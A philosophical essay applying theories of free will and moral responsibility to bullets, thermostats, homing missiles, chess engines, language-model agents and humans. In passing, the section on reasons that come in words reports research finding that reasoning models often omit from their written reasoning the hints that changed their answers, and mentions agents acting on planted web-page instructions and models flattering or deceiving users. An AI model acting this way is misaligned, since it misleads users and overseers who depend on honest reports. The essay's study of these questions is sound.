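List's definitions make the problem worse. If a ranking of states counts as a desire, a chess engine's evaluation function seems to be one, and the board stored in its memory looks like a representation of how things are. By this standard, the engine already has beliefs and desires, though very narrow ones. List can exclude it only by insisting that agency must explain its behavior better than the alternatives do.

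### Dennett's chess computer

Dennett had used a chess computer to support nearly the opposite conclusion in "Intentional Systems" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1971). He distinguished three ways of predicting what such a machine will do. From the physical stance, we calculate its next state from its present one and the laws of nature. From the design stance, we ignore the physics and rely on what we know about how the program works. From the intentional stance, we assume that the machine wants to win and knows the position, and ask which move would be most rational.

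Dennett thought the best chess computers had already become too complicated for anyone, including their designers, to predict in practice from their physics or programs. A human opponent's best hope was to treat the computer as an intelligent player and look for its best move. In 1971 he claimed only that we can predict and explain the computer by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and that whether to do so is a practical decision. He didn't claim that it really had them. By 2009 he had put it more strongly, and List quotes him as saying that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system.

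Engines have since become far stronger than any human player, which has made Dennett's method less exact, because anyone who could reliably work out Stockfish's best move would have to play as well as Stockfish. People can still make rougher predictions, for example that the engine will take an undefended queen unless it has a better move, and that it will beat a beginner. These predictions are very useful because a spectator can make them without having seen any of the program's code.

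We can also predict the engine's moves exactly, without mentioning its aims, by running a copy of it. But it is hard to call this an explanation, because watching a second engine give up a bishop doesn't tell us why the first one did. A more serious alternative to explaining the move by agency is to say that the engine's search gave this line the highest value against the best replies. List leaves open in his footnote whether that explanation avoids agency or is only a more precise statement of the engine's aim.

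A strong modern engine seems to come closer to meeting List's own standard than his discussion suggests. In the preprint, List says that a system complex enough to make non-intentional explanations "practically infeasible" could warrant the attribution of free will in the way that people do. An engine that evaluates positions with a trained network fits this description better than one whose programmers wrote every value by hand. In the abstract of the first version, from late 2024, List asked whether it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view a system as an agent. In later versions, he asks only for good explanatory reasons to do so, a standard that should be easier for an engine to meet.

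List could accept this result with little change to his view. He says that agency can be rich or narrow and the range of choices wide or small, so judgments of free will may come in degrees. An engine that can only choose chess moves would have very little free will.

### Whether free will can depend on what we are able to explain

Suppose engineers invent a tool that turns any trained network into a page of simple rules without reference to goals. Once they apply it to Stockfish, nobody needs to talk about what the engine wants. If free will consisted in our needing such talk, the engine could have had free will before the tool was applied and lost it afterward, although nothing in the engine had changed.

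List avoids this by treating explanation as evidence of agency, not as what agency consists in. He compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself. He also compares agency to gravity, which we have reason to believe in because it explains how things move, but which existed before anybody had the explanation. Here he departs from Dennett, whose definition many people find too dependent on the interpreter.

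This is a better view, but it makes the denial of free will less secure, because a machine might be an agent even if we can explain its behaviour without treating it as one. List can reply that we should not credit things with capacities we do not need to explain what they do, and for the thermostat this seems sensible. It gives us a good reason not to believe that the thermostat has free will, but it does not prove that it has none.

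List thinks the evidence for free will in human beings is very strong. Economics, political science and history all explain what people do by treating them as agents who choose. Without that assumption, we would have to explain a vote the way we explain the movement of air molecules. He treats free will as a working hypothesis supported by the success of these sciences.

### Holding less of the past fixed

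Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, criticises List's account of levels, which List first worked out for human beings. Wright imagines a deterministic device that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if the atom goes through, and a green light if it hits the surround. Seen from outside, the device is in the same state before every firing, so on List's account either light is possible. The question is whether, when the red light comes on, the green one could have come on instead.

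According to Wright, List has to say that the green light can come on. But suppose a detector measures each atom's velocity after its release, and we know from long experience which velocities take an atom through the slit. Once we knew from the reading that the green light would not come on this time, we would stop saying that it can. Wright draws the same conclusion about a man in London who wonders on Friday whether to visit Manchester and stays at home. If the laws of physics had already determined that the atoms of his body would be in London on Saturday, his body could not have been in Manchester that day. Since he cannot go anywhere without his body, he could not have been there either.

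List would reject the step from the atoms to the body because it moves from one level of description to another. Wright uses the slit to argue that the step is allowed. List could reply that the device is not an agent, but this does not help him much, because his explanation of how alternatives arise applies equally to agents and coins. He could also reply that the detector changes the question, because someone who has its reading is no longer asking what is possible given the device's outside state. This seems correct, but we still have to decide which of the two questions matters for freedom.

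*No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) supports this point with the example of a video game. The player sees a game state that two different strings of code could have produced, one leading to victory and the other to defeat. The screen looks the same in either case, so both results seem open to her. If she learns which string is running, she learns that only one result was ever open. The article suggests that alternatives of this kind reflect only what the player, or the psychologist, doesn't know.

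The article also argues that List, like older compatibilists, has to let some of the past or the laws vary to get a second possible future at any level under determinism, as David Lewis did openly. *No Easy Compatibilism* reports List's reply that the Consequence Argument makes a category mistake, because it applies "nobody has a choice about" to statements of physics. But it makes sense to say that nobody has a choice about whether there is an electron in a particle collider, and this might even be false if someone can press a button that puts one there.

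The objection defeats any claim that levels of description remove the problem. List's alternatives depend on ignoring some physical differences, much as the broad reading of Taylor and Dennett does. He adds a reason for ignoring those particular differences, which is that our best theories of human action do not include them. This reason is respectable and less arbitrary than choosing a range of similar situations by intuition. An incompatibilist will answer that those theories were never meant to establish what is really possible.

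### Open options and a fixed choice

Ville Kokko has nearly the opposite worry, that List leaves too much undetermined. In *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will* (2023), Kokko imagines someone who has good reasons to do one thing and none to do another. If a complete description of her reasons leaves both possible, she may do the wrong one in spite of them. She would have more control if her reasons determined what she did.

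List and the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz had tried to answer this worry by distinguishing what an agent can do from what she can do with endorsement. On their view, Luther could have recanted, but not while keeping his values. Kokko asks whether Luther might then have recanted despite his convictions. If so, he was lucky that he didn't. If not, his convictions determined what he did, and he had no alternative once we take them into account.

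Kokko's solution is to treat the options as open and the choice among them as deterministic. The engine in the first section, whose two legal moves were worth −1 and 0, shows how this works. If we know only the rules of chess, both moves are open. If we also know the values and the engine's rule for choosing a move, it must play the move worth 0.

Kokko adds that the sciences List appeals to already model people as having a set of options and a function for choosing among them. Ideally, the function predicts exactly one choice. If Kokko is right, the success of economics supports the belief that people have options, but not the belief that their choices are indeterministic.

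The repair makes List's theory more plausible, but it also removes a difference between people and chess engines, since a minimax engine has this same structure. Kokko thinks it also matters whether the choice responds properly to the agent's reasons. A kleptomaniac who steals in every shop is not free, because she steals however good her reasons are not to.

### Free will without responsibility

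List's critics also doubt that what he describes is the kind of free will people argue about. Wright points out that explaining a practice does not justify it. An anthropologist may explain an ancient religious rite by what the worshippers believed, without showing that their gods existed. Likewise, economists may need to assume that people have options, but this does not show that anybody deserves blame. List answered in correspondence that responsibility belongs to the level of agents, not particles. Wright agrees, but replies that our ideas about responsibility might still require something that determinism rules out.

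*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, makes the related objection that List confuses functional autonomy with the free will that makes someone responsible. Functional autonomy is the ability to pursue a goal flexibly without constant human help. If the two were treated as the same, a developer could avoid blame by saying that the system had made the decision. The philosophers attribute strong free will only to beings that can revise their ultimate goals in light of their values, and they think this ability requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt.

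This reading of List is unfair. In the March preprint, he says explicitly that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, since responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. Many animals have free will in his sense and are not to blame for anything. A developer who argued that a program must carry the blame because it has free will would ignore this distinction.

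The critics have a stronger objection about consciousness. List holds that a system could have free will without experiencing anything, because we can describe free will from the outside. But *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* cites studies in which people credited robots with free will only if they took the robots to be conscious. Such studies cannot settle what free will is, but they count somewhat against List because he intends his three conditions to capture a common-sense understanding of it.

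### The verdict on the six cases

| Case | Does agency explain it better? | Free will, on List's view |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | No, mechanics is enough | No |
| Thermostat | No, a simple rule is enough | No |
| Homing missile | No, its guidance law is enough | No |
| Chess engine | List thinks not, though a strong modern engine may be an exception | No, or very little |
| Language-model agent | Often, on long and varied tasks | Possibly, to some degree |
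| Human adult | Yes | Yes |

List does not discuss the homing missile, but by his standard it clearly lacks free will. Saying that the missile "wants" to destroy a bomber helps a pilot who needs to get out of its way, but it wrongly suggests that the missile would ignore a flare if it had enough information to tell the flare from the bomber. The guidance law correctly implies that the missile will follow whatever its seeker is tracking. So the guidance law, unlike the table of chess moves, is both short and more accurate than an explanation that appeals to agency.

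The language-model agent has a better claim to free will, because its tasks are too varied for any simple rule that we know of to explain its behavior. The philosopher Frank Martela studied two such agents and concluded that they meet all three conditions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he does not claim that any current system has free will. He thinks that whether language models have stable beliefs is largely an empirical question, since a model may give inconsistent answers when users reword a question. Many of these systems do nothing until someone gives them a task, but List does not count this against them. He compares such a system between tasks to a hibernating animal.

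## Compatibilists who ask for responsiveness to reasons or reflection on desires

List asks whether a machine's own beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is going on, not on what caused it.

Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, defends this idea with an example from Donald Davidson. A climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope and knows he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused the man to fall, but he did not let go intentionally, and Di Nucci thinks this is because the climber had no control over his hands. Similarly, suppose that entering the coordinates of a fuel depot into a missile triggers a fault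 that jams its fins, and the missile happens to come down on the depot. The coordinates would have caused the hit even though the missile did not steer itself there.

### Guidance by a mechanism and guidance by an agent

Frankfurt calls behaviour purposive if something is ready to adjust its course when a disturbance would interfere with it, and if whatever explains the disturbance does not also explain the adjustment. A gust explains why a missile is off course, and the sensor and the autopilot explain why it turns back. The marble in the bowl is harder to classify. The push that displaces it also raises it to the height from which it rolls back, so the push arguably explains both movements, but the shape of the bowl also helps explain why the marble returns.

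Guidance does not require any actual adjustment. In Frankfurt's best-known example, a driver coasts downhill, satisfied with the car's speed and direction, and never touches the wheel or the brake. He is still guiding the car because he is prepared to intervene and able to do so. Similarly, in perfectly still air, a missile might fly along the same line as a bullet without moving its fins. Only the missile's flight would be purposive, because only the missile would have corrected its course if it had deviated.

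Purposive behaviour is not always action, however. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter 2023) explains Frankfurt's example of the pupil of the eye, which widens as the light fades. A mechanism in the person guides the pupil, but the person does not, whereas she does guide her hand when she reaches for the lamp. The agent need not be human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Frankfurt's spider, which is active in a modest way because it directly controls its own legs as it walks across a table.

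It is hard to say what could play the agent's part in a missile. The autopilot compensates for gusts, but Frankfurt distinguishes mechanisms of this kind from the agent. The crew are agents, but they don't guide the missile after launch unless they have a radio link. The remaining candidate is the missile as a whole, and the spider example gives this answer some support. We can tell a missile's turn from the push of a crosswind, just as we can tell a spider's walking from its sliding across the table in a draught.

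The pupil is more of a problem. A person can use her hand to reach for the lamp or for a book, and she can stop halfway, but she cannot put her pupils to different uses. That is a good reason to treat the hand's movement as hers and the pupils' as something that goes on in her. Some heat-seeking missiles have a cooler that keeps the detector at a steady low temperature, compensating for disturbances just as the autopilot does. Nothing in the missile puts the fins to one use rather than another, so we don't have the same reason to call the steering the missile's own doing and the cooling a process inside it. If we draw that distinction anyway, it seems to reflect our interest in where the missile goes. A defender of the missile could answer that a spider may not be much more able to put its legs to different uses, and Frankfurt counted the spider as an agent.

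The account also has trouble with people. If a physiotherapist moves a patient's arm up and down with a loose grip, the patient could stop her at any time, but the patient isn't moving the arm. So being ready to intervene does not seem to be enough for action. Alfred Mele argues that it is not necessary either. In his version of the coasting case, which Carter reports, a mind-reading demon would paralyse the driver if he decided to brake. The driver is happy to coast, the demon never intervenes, and the coasting still seems to be something the driver does.

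Frankfurt cannot easily dismiss the demon, because in 1969 he used a similar device to argue that a person can be responsible without being able to do otherwise. In his example, someone decides on his own to do something, and a hidden controller who would have forced him to do it if he had wavered never has to step in. In another paper, Di Nucci argues that this argument is incompatible with the guidance account. If acting requires the ability to intervene, the hidden controller takes away the agent's guidance as well as his alternatives.

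A missile test suggests a solution. A safety officer watches the flight and will blow up the missile if it leaves its corridor. It would be odd to say that her presence stops the autopilot from steering. The relevant question is whether the autopilot would correct a deviation if no one interfered, and her plans don't affect the answer.

### Desires about desires

Even if a spider acts, it is not a person, and Frankfurt had already proposed an account of the difference in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug or get on with one's work. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act, and he is mainly interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be her will.

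Not every second-order desire is a volition. A doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better, but not want the craving to move him to take it. He may even lock the drug away first.

Frankfurt calls an agent without second-order volitions a wanton. He counts all nonhuman animals that have desires as wantons, along with very young children. He explains what they lack by comparing three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it, always without success. His will is not free, because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by. The wanton addict takes the drug without caring which of his desires moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. His will is not free either, since the craving would move him whether he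 liked it or not, but he takes the drug of his own free will, and Frankfurt thinks he may be morally responsible for taking it.

Frankfurt says that a wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but never considers whether he wants to be moved by his desires. This describes a chess engine well, if we allow that the engine has desires. It never evaluates whether to try to win, however many positions it searches. The missile is too simple to have even the wanton addict's inner conflict, because nothing in it could oppose its tendency to follow its target.

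Frankfurt says that being a person does not depend on belonging to any particular species, so his account allows that a machine could be one. The machine would need at least two desires that could conflict and a preference about which of them moves it to act. For its will to be free, that preference would also have to be able to determine which desire it acts on.

A structure of this kind is not hard to build. Suppose a heating system has one program that sets the thermostat to 21 °C for comfort and another that sets it to 17 °C to save fuel. A supervisor program chooses between them according to the price of gas. The supervisor seems to have a preference about which "desire" is effective, and that preference always prevails. Hardly anyone would call the heating system a person with free will. Frankfurt could reply that the supervisor follows one more rule and does not care which program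 sets the thermostat. But he also says that a second-order volition is only a preference, and that someone may form one capriciously, so he cannot require much caring. The better reply is probably that the heating system has no desires, which makes their order irrelevant.

Gary Watson raised a related objection about human beings. If second-order volitions are simply more desires, adding them to a conflict gives the person more competing desires without explaining why any of them is more truly the person's own. Frankfurt anticipated part of this objection, arguing that someone who commits himself decisively to one desire does not need a third-order desire to back it up, because the commitment settles the question at every level. This avoids an endless series of higher-order desires, but it depends heavily on what a decisive commitment is.

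In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson distinguishes what a person desires from what she values. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, although he sees no value in doing so. For Watson, an action is unfree when what a person values most is not what moves her. A standard chess engine cannot be unfree in this way, because it plays the move with the highest value, so its values and its motivation cannot differ. But Watson thinks the question of free action arises only where the two can differ, so it does not seem to arise for the engine. The engine's inability to be unfree in this way therefore does not imply that it has a freedom the squash player lacks.

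A language-model agent is a more promising candidate. Training may incline a model both to agree with its users and to correct their mistakes. If asked, it may write that it would rather be moved by the truth. This is weak evidence, because the model has learned from many people who write such things. A better test would be to let the agent keep a file of standing instructions for itself and see whether it adds a warning against flattery that nobody requested, keeps the warning from one task to the next, and flatters less as a result. Frankfurt thought that causes beyond a person's control might determine that she has a free will, so on his view it would not be an objection that all this could be traced to the agent's training.

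### Receptivity and reactivity

Someone can have exactly the will he wants and be badly out of touch with the world, as a contented fanatic might be. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza therefore look at how the process behind an action responds to reasons. Their book *Responsibility and Control* (1998) introduces "guidance control" with a learner driver in a car with dual controls. She turns right, as her instructor wants. If she had begun to turn left, the instructor would have forced the car to the right, so she could not have made it go left. But she guided it to the right, and Fischer and Ravizza think this is the kind of control that moral responsibility requires.

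They call the process that actually leads to an action its mechanism. Deliberation would be one mechanism, and a reflex or an irresistible urge another. To test an action, we keep the mechanism the same and ask what it would do if the reasons were different. The instructor's plans don't count, since they aren't part of the learner's mechanism. An agent has guidance control if the mechanism is "moderately" responsive to reasons and is the agent's own, which depends partly on its history.

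Moderate responsiveness combines a fairly strict requirement with a lenient one. The strict one concerns receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to recognise reasons in a regular pattern that an observer could understand and that has some basis in reality. Suppose a man would see a ticket price of $1,000 as a reason to skip a concert, but not a price of $2,000. He recognises a reason, but he fails the requirement because we could not understand the pattern in his judgments.

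The lenient requirement concerns reactivity, the capacity to act on the reasons one recognises. An agent meets it if the same mechanism would lead them to do otherwise in response to at least one sufficient reason. The requirement has to be lenient because people often do what they know they have good reason not to do, and we blame them for it. A student who watches television the night before an exam may know that she should be studying. If she would have switched it off for $1,000, she could react to reasons, even though she did not act on her reason to study.

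Mele thinks this is too lenient. He imagines a man so afraid of leaving home that he misses his daughter's wedding next door. The man would go out if his house were on fire, so he reacts to at least one sufficient reason, but it seems harsh to hold him responsible for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza can reply that a fire would trigger a different mechanism, because they allow that some incentives give a person energy he did not have before. That may be true of this man, but if we can always assign an awkward reaction to another mechanism, the test has no definite result until someone says how to tell mechanisms apart. In a program, we could at least identify the mechanism by the code that ran.

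### A free queen and a hostage

We can apply the test to a chess engine by changing its reasons without changing its program. By a common rule of thumb, a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five.

| What is different | What a strong engine does |
|---|---|
| The opponent leaves a queen undefended | Takes the queen |
| A rook is undefended as well | Still takes the queen |
| Taking the queen would allow checkmate in three moves | Leaves the queen alone |
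| A kidnapper will free a hostage if the engine loses | Takes the queen |

The first three results form a pattern that any chess player can follow: the engine takes the larger gain unless doing so would lose too much elsewhere. It is more receptive to reasons within chess than any human being, and at least as reactive to them. A person may see that a capture loses the game and play it anyway out of greed or irritation, whereas the engine plays the move its search ranks highest. If the game itself can supply reasons for a program, the engine easily passes this part of the test.

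The hostage makes no difference to the engine's move, because a chess engine typically receives only the position, the time on the clock and a few settings, none of which the hostage changes. This is a failure of receptivity, since the engine does not recognise the reason at all, whereas a callous player might recognise it and disregard it.

Suppose a programmer adds a switch that reverses the evaluation, so that the engine searches for losing moves. Someone who hears about the hostage can now flip the switch to make the engine lose. But the engine responds to the switch and not to the hostage, since it would do the same if a bored child flipped it. The programmer and the person at the switch have responded to the reason by using the engine.

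One can regard this narrowness as a failure of control or as a limit on what the engine controls. The same event can have several descriptions. On Davidson's theory, as Di Nucci explains, a man who flips a switch may do so intentionally under the description "turning on the light" but not under some other description. The engine's capture is both "winning a queen" and "leaving the hostage in danger", but the engine controls it only under the first description. A thermostat controls a room's temperature even though it does not respond to humidity, and the engine likewise controls its chess even though it does not respond to the kidnapper's offer.

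However, narrowness can become a failure of control even within chess. Suppose the arbiter announces that today any player who captures a queen forfeits the game. Because the engine does not respond to the announcement, it takes the queen and loses the game it was trying to win. The hostage case shows only a limit of scope, because the hostage was a reason to have a different aim.

### Reasons that come in words

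A language-model agent can take in both the announcement and the kidnapper's offer, since both are text. If it plays by passing positions to a chess engine, it can stop asking the engine for good moves and begin to lose. This makes it receptive to a kind of reason that Stockfish cannot register, but a single success would not establish that it recognises such reasons in a regular pattern.

An experimenter could vary the offer. If the agent gives up the game for one hostage, it should also do so for ten. It should respond the same way if the message is in French or in a row of a table. It should not give up the game because a stranger would like to win a trophy. An agent that responds correctly to the message in English but not in a table has an irregular pattern, like the man with the concert ticket. A planted instruction on a web page poses a different problem, since the agent may treat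 it as a reason when it isn't one.

It also matters whether the reason an agent states is the one it acts on. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for later ones. The models responded to the hints, but anyone who relied on their written reasoning would often have misjudged what they were responding to.

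This does not show that the models are unresponsive to reasons. People also give sincere explanations that leave out what influenced them, and Fischer and Ravizza ask about the mechanism, not the agent's account of it. But it does mean that testing the models requires changing the reasons and watching the actions, as with the engine. Frank Martela concludes that two such agents meet List's conditions for free will, but this does not settle whether they are responsive to reasons, because List's conditions do not require an agent to recognise reasons in a regular pattern.

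### Why control is not enough for blame

Fischer and Ravizza require that some of the reasons an agent recognises be moral ones. Otherwise, a clever animal or a small child might count as morally responsible for whatever it does skilfully. A dog that steals a sausage only when nobody is looking responds to reasons in a regular way and controls its actions well. We may scold the dog, but mostly to train it.

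According to the British philosopher Peter Strawson, the missing element is membership of the moral community. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he describes blame as one of a set of connected attitudes that includes indignation, resentment and an offender's own guilt. When we feel indignant at someone, we withdraw some goodwill from him because he has disregarded a demand that we make of one another, but we continue to treat him as a person to whom the demand applies. Strawson contrasts this with the "objective" attitude, in which we study or manage someone as we might a difficult piece of equipment.

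The objective attitude is the only sensible one to take towards a missile. If it turns towards the wrong aircraft, engineers look for the fault, and withdrawing goodwill from it would make no sense. Strawson accepts that blame and punishment help regulate behaviour, but thinks it is a mistake to treat them only as tools for doing so. If he is right, retraining a language model after it has deceived a user is not in itself blaming it, even if the retraining works better than any punishment.

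To answer for its actions, a machine would need at least to understand what is demanded of it and be able to accept that it had failed to comply. A language model can identify which of two actions is crueller and write an apology. But a psychopath can often do both, and many philosophers doubt that he is fully responsible if other people's suffering gives him no reason to stop. The dispute about language models will therefore probably depend on what recognising a moral reason requires. If it means drawing the right distinctions and acting on them, a future model could qualify, and some models may already come close. But if it requires being able to care or feel guilt, good behaviour alone will not be enough evidence that a model qualifies.

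Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders tried to avoid this dispute. List quotes their view that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. They distinguish being accountable, which means being the source of a good or bad effect that we may then correct, from being responsible, which makes praise and blame appropriate. In their terms, a missile might be accountable. The distinction can help someone decide whether to repair a machine or withdraw it from use, but it does not answer Strawson's question about blame.

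Philosophers dispute whether guidance control is enough even for human responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility and Subverting Causes*, Andy Taylor (2010) argues that neither Frankfurt's conditions nor Fischer's are sufficient for direct responsibility, meaning responsibility that we do not trace back to something the person did earlier. A drunk driver is a standard case of indirect responsibility. He may have little control over the car when he hits someone, but he had control when he started drinking. People who launch missiles are often in a similar position, because they can do nothing more once the missile has gone.

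### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" over weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define this control, building on Fischer and Ravizza. In their account, the mechanism that has to respond to reasons can extend beyond a person's head to include the weapon and the organisation that uses it. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

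The tracking condition corresponds to responsiveness to reasons. It requires the whole system, people and machine together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users and to the relevant facts where it operates. Suppose a crew fires a missile at what they take to be a bomber, and their reason for firing would disappear if it were an airliner. If the missile would fly on even then and nobody could call it back, the system does not track that reason during the flight. It may have tracked the reason before launch, if the procedure for identifying targets would have prevented the crew from firing at an airliner.

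Giving a person an abort button does not always solve the problem. Suppose the missile and the aircraft are 9 km apart and approach each other at 1,200 metres per second, which leaves 7.5 seconds before they meet. If the operator needs five seconds to recognise an airliner and the missile needs three seconds' warning to turn away, her order will come half a second too late. She is "in the loop", as engineers say, but she does not control the outcome. On this account, a more autonomous missile that could reliably recognise airliners might be under better human control than one with a button.

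The tracing condition corresponds to the requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. A large organisation can easily violate this condition. The engineers may know exactly what the seeker will follow but not where the army will use it, while the operator knows the place but has learned only to press a button when a light turns red. Their combined knowledge would be enough if one person had it.

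The account extends guidance control sensibly because it does not imply that the missile recognises moral reasons. Its weak point is the word "relevant". The commander may want to destroy the aircraft at almost any cost, the law may forbid it, and the designer may have had a different kind of war in mind. A weapon cannot track all these reasons at once. Someone has to decide whose reasons count, and the analogy with a single person's mechanism is little help in deciding this.

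### The responsibility gap

The tracing condition also addresses a problem that Andreas Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this is fair only if they can control the machine and predict its behaviour well enough. A machine that keeps learning in use may change its own rules, and then nobody may be able to predict what it will do. He concluded that we must either give up such machines or accept that some of their actions are nobody's responsibility.

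Leela illustrates the first half of this argument, since its developers could not predict which move its trained network will favour in a new position. An unexpected chess move harms nobody, but a weapon or a medical program could be just as hard to predict, and its errors could injure people.

One reply is that people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they cannot predict the outcome. If a guidance system mistakes a decoy for its target once in every 50 firings, an army that fires 200 missiles should expect about four mistakes. It cannot predict which missiles will go to decoys, but it chose to fire them all. Similarly, a man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park does not have to know whom it will bite. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would add that an organisation should not use a system that nobody understands well enough to answer for. On this view, the gap is a fault in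 how people design and deploy the machine, and they may be to blame for it.

A person can be fully responsible for an outcome even when others are involved. In a footnote to the 1971 paper, Frankfurt describes a light that comes on when someone flicks either of two switches. Two people, unaware of each other, each flick one switch at the same moment. Neither is solely responsible for the light, but he thinks each is fully responsible. A commander who fires a weapon recklessly is therefore no less responsible if its manufacturer was reckless too.

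The reply is weaker if a machine learns in conditions unlike those it was tested in. The army may then have no figure comparable to one in 50, and everyone involved may have taken all reasonable care. If the machine kills someone, we could call this an accident, as we would if a well-maintained bridge collapsed in a freak storm. Matthias's supporters will find the comparison unsatisfying because the machine picked its victim, and we would blame a soldier who did the same. A law can still make the manufacturer compensate the family without proof of fault, but that would not make the manufacturer blameworthy, and in a case like this there may be nobody who deserves blame.

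### The verdict on the six cases

| Case | On Frankfurt's accounts | Reasons it can respond to | Morally responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | Not purposive | None | No |
| Thermostat | Purposive, with only a mechanism to guide it | None, unless a temperature counts as a reason | No |
| Homing missile | Purposive, and an agent only if it resembles the spider | At most, the movement of whatever it is tracking | No, though its makers and users may be |
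| Chess engine | At most a wanton | Reasons within chess | No |
| Language-model agent | Probably a wanton | Many kinds, perhaps irregularly | Doubtful |
| Human adult | Usually a person | A wide range, including moral reasons | Usually |

Frankfurt's test and the test of reasons-responsiveness could give different results for a future language-model agent. Such an agent might recognise moral reasons in a regular way and act on them, but have no preference about which of its motives it acts on. Frankfurt would class it as a wanton. Fischer and Ravizza do not require desires about desires, so they could hold it responsible if the mechanism it acts from is its own.

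## The view that machines have no agency of their own

Fischer and Ravizza hold a person responsible for an action only if the mechanism that produces it is her own. Some philosophers think that nothing in a machine, whether a mechanism, a goal or a decision, can be the machine's own in the way that matters. They would say that even a missile that hit every target was carrying out its crew's wishes and not acting for itself.

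### A target but no need

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas attacked the 1943 paper on feedback and purpose, and he included a version of the attack in his book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He distinguished having a purpose from carrying one out. A torpedo carries out the purpose of the crew that fires it. It does not need to hit its target, whereas a fox that keeps missing rabbits will starve. Jonas thought that sensing and moving amount to purposive behaviour only when a need connects them, and that Wiener and his colleagues had described the sensors and motors but left out the need.

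For Jonas, needs begin with metabolism. An organism must keep taking in matter and rebuilding itself or it will cease to exist. Even tardigrades, tiny animals that can survive for years in a dried state with almost no metabolism, have to feed once water revives them. A torpedo can lie in a store for a year and still be the same torpedo, and nothing it does keeps it in existence.

As *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) explains, Jonas based the reality of purpose on phenomenology, the study of experience from the inside, rather than on scientific explanation. We know from experience what it is to need food, and we recognise the same need in other living creatures. This may well be how we get the idea of purpose, but it gives us no way to tell whether an unfamiliar machine needs anything, except by comparing it with ourselves.

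### An individual with its own norms

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives a definition that is easier to apply to machines. It requires an agent to be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, to be an active source of its interactions with them, and to regulate those interactions by its own norms. Someone with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the tremor is not an action because it follows none of her norms. A kitten that lies against its mother gets the warmth it needs, but the mother is the active source of that warmth. A bacterium that swims towards its food meets all three conditions.

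It is harder than it looks to say what makes something an active source. The 1943 classification relied on energy, which made a soaring bird passive. Barandiaran and colleagues think this test fails because a gliding bird plainly acts, using slight movements to exploit the wind. A statistical test of which side influences the other does no better, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it spend nearly the whole descent in the same way. They ask instead whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. In simplified form:

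dS/dt = F(S, E; p)

dE/dt = G(S, E; p)

Δp = H(S)

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and p is a condition that their interaction depends on. The equations for S and E are symmetrical because each affects the other, but the equation for p is one-sided because the system itself alters that condition for a limited time. The diver does this when she pushes off with her legs, after which gravity determines nearly all of her motion.

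A missile seems to pass this part of the test, because tilting its fins changes how the air acts on it. But it is not the required kind of individual, which is a network of processes that each depend on another and help keep another going, so that any of them would run down in isolation. In a bacterium, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that they can react. A missile's battery powers its autopilot, but the autopilot does nothing to sustain the battery, and either would last if stored separately.

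A self-sustaining network also has norms, because some events keep it going and others break it up. Swimming into poison is a failure for a bacterium even if no one observes it. A missile's miss is a failure only for the army that fired it, since the missile destroys itself when it hits. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, describes agents as systems in which goals take the place of equilibria. This helps distinguish a bacterium, which dies if it never finds food, from the marble in the bowl, which is still a marble if it never returns to the bottom.

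The definition doesn't easily account for self-sacrifice. It counts a change in behaviour as adaptive only if the change helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system, yet a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends certainly acts. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that norms need not serve bodily survival, since they allow that habits and social roles may also sustain themselves. Perhaps the soldier preserves his identity as a loyal comrade for the second or two before he dies. But if briefly preserving a social identity is enough for agency, it's hard to see why an agent should need a metabolism.

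Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so their definition excludes most present machines but allows for machine agency in principle. They rule out systems that only optimise a function someone else fixed, which fairly describes a chess engine.

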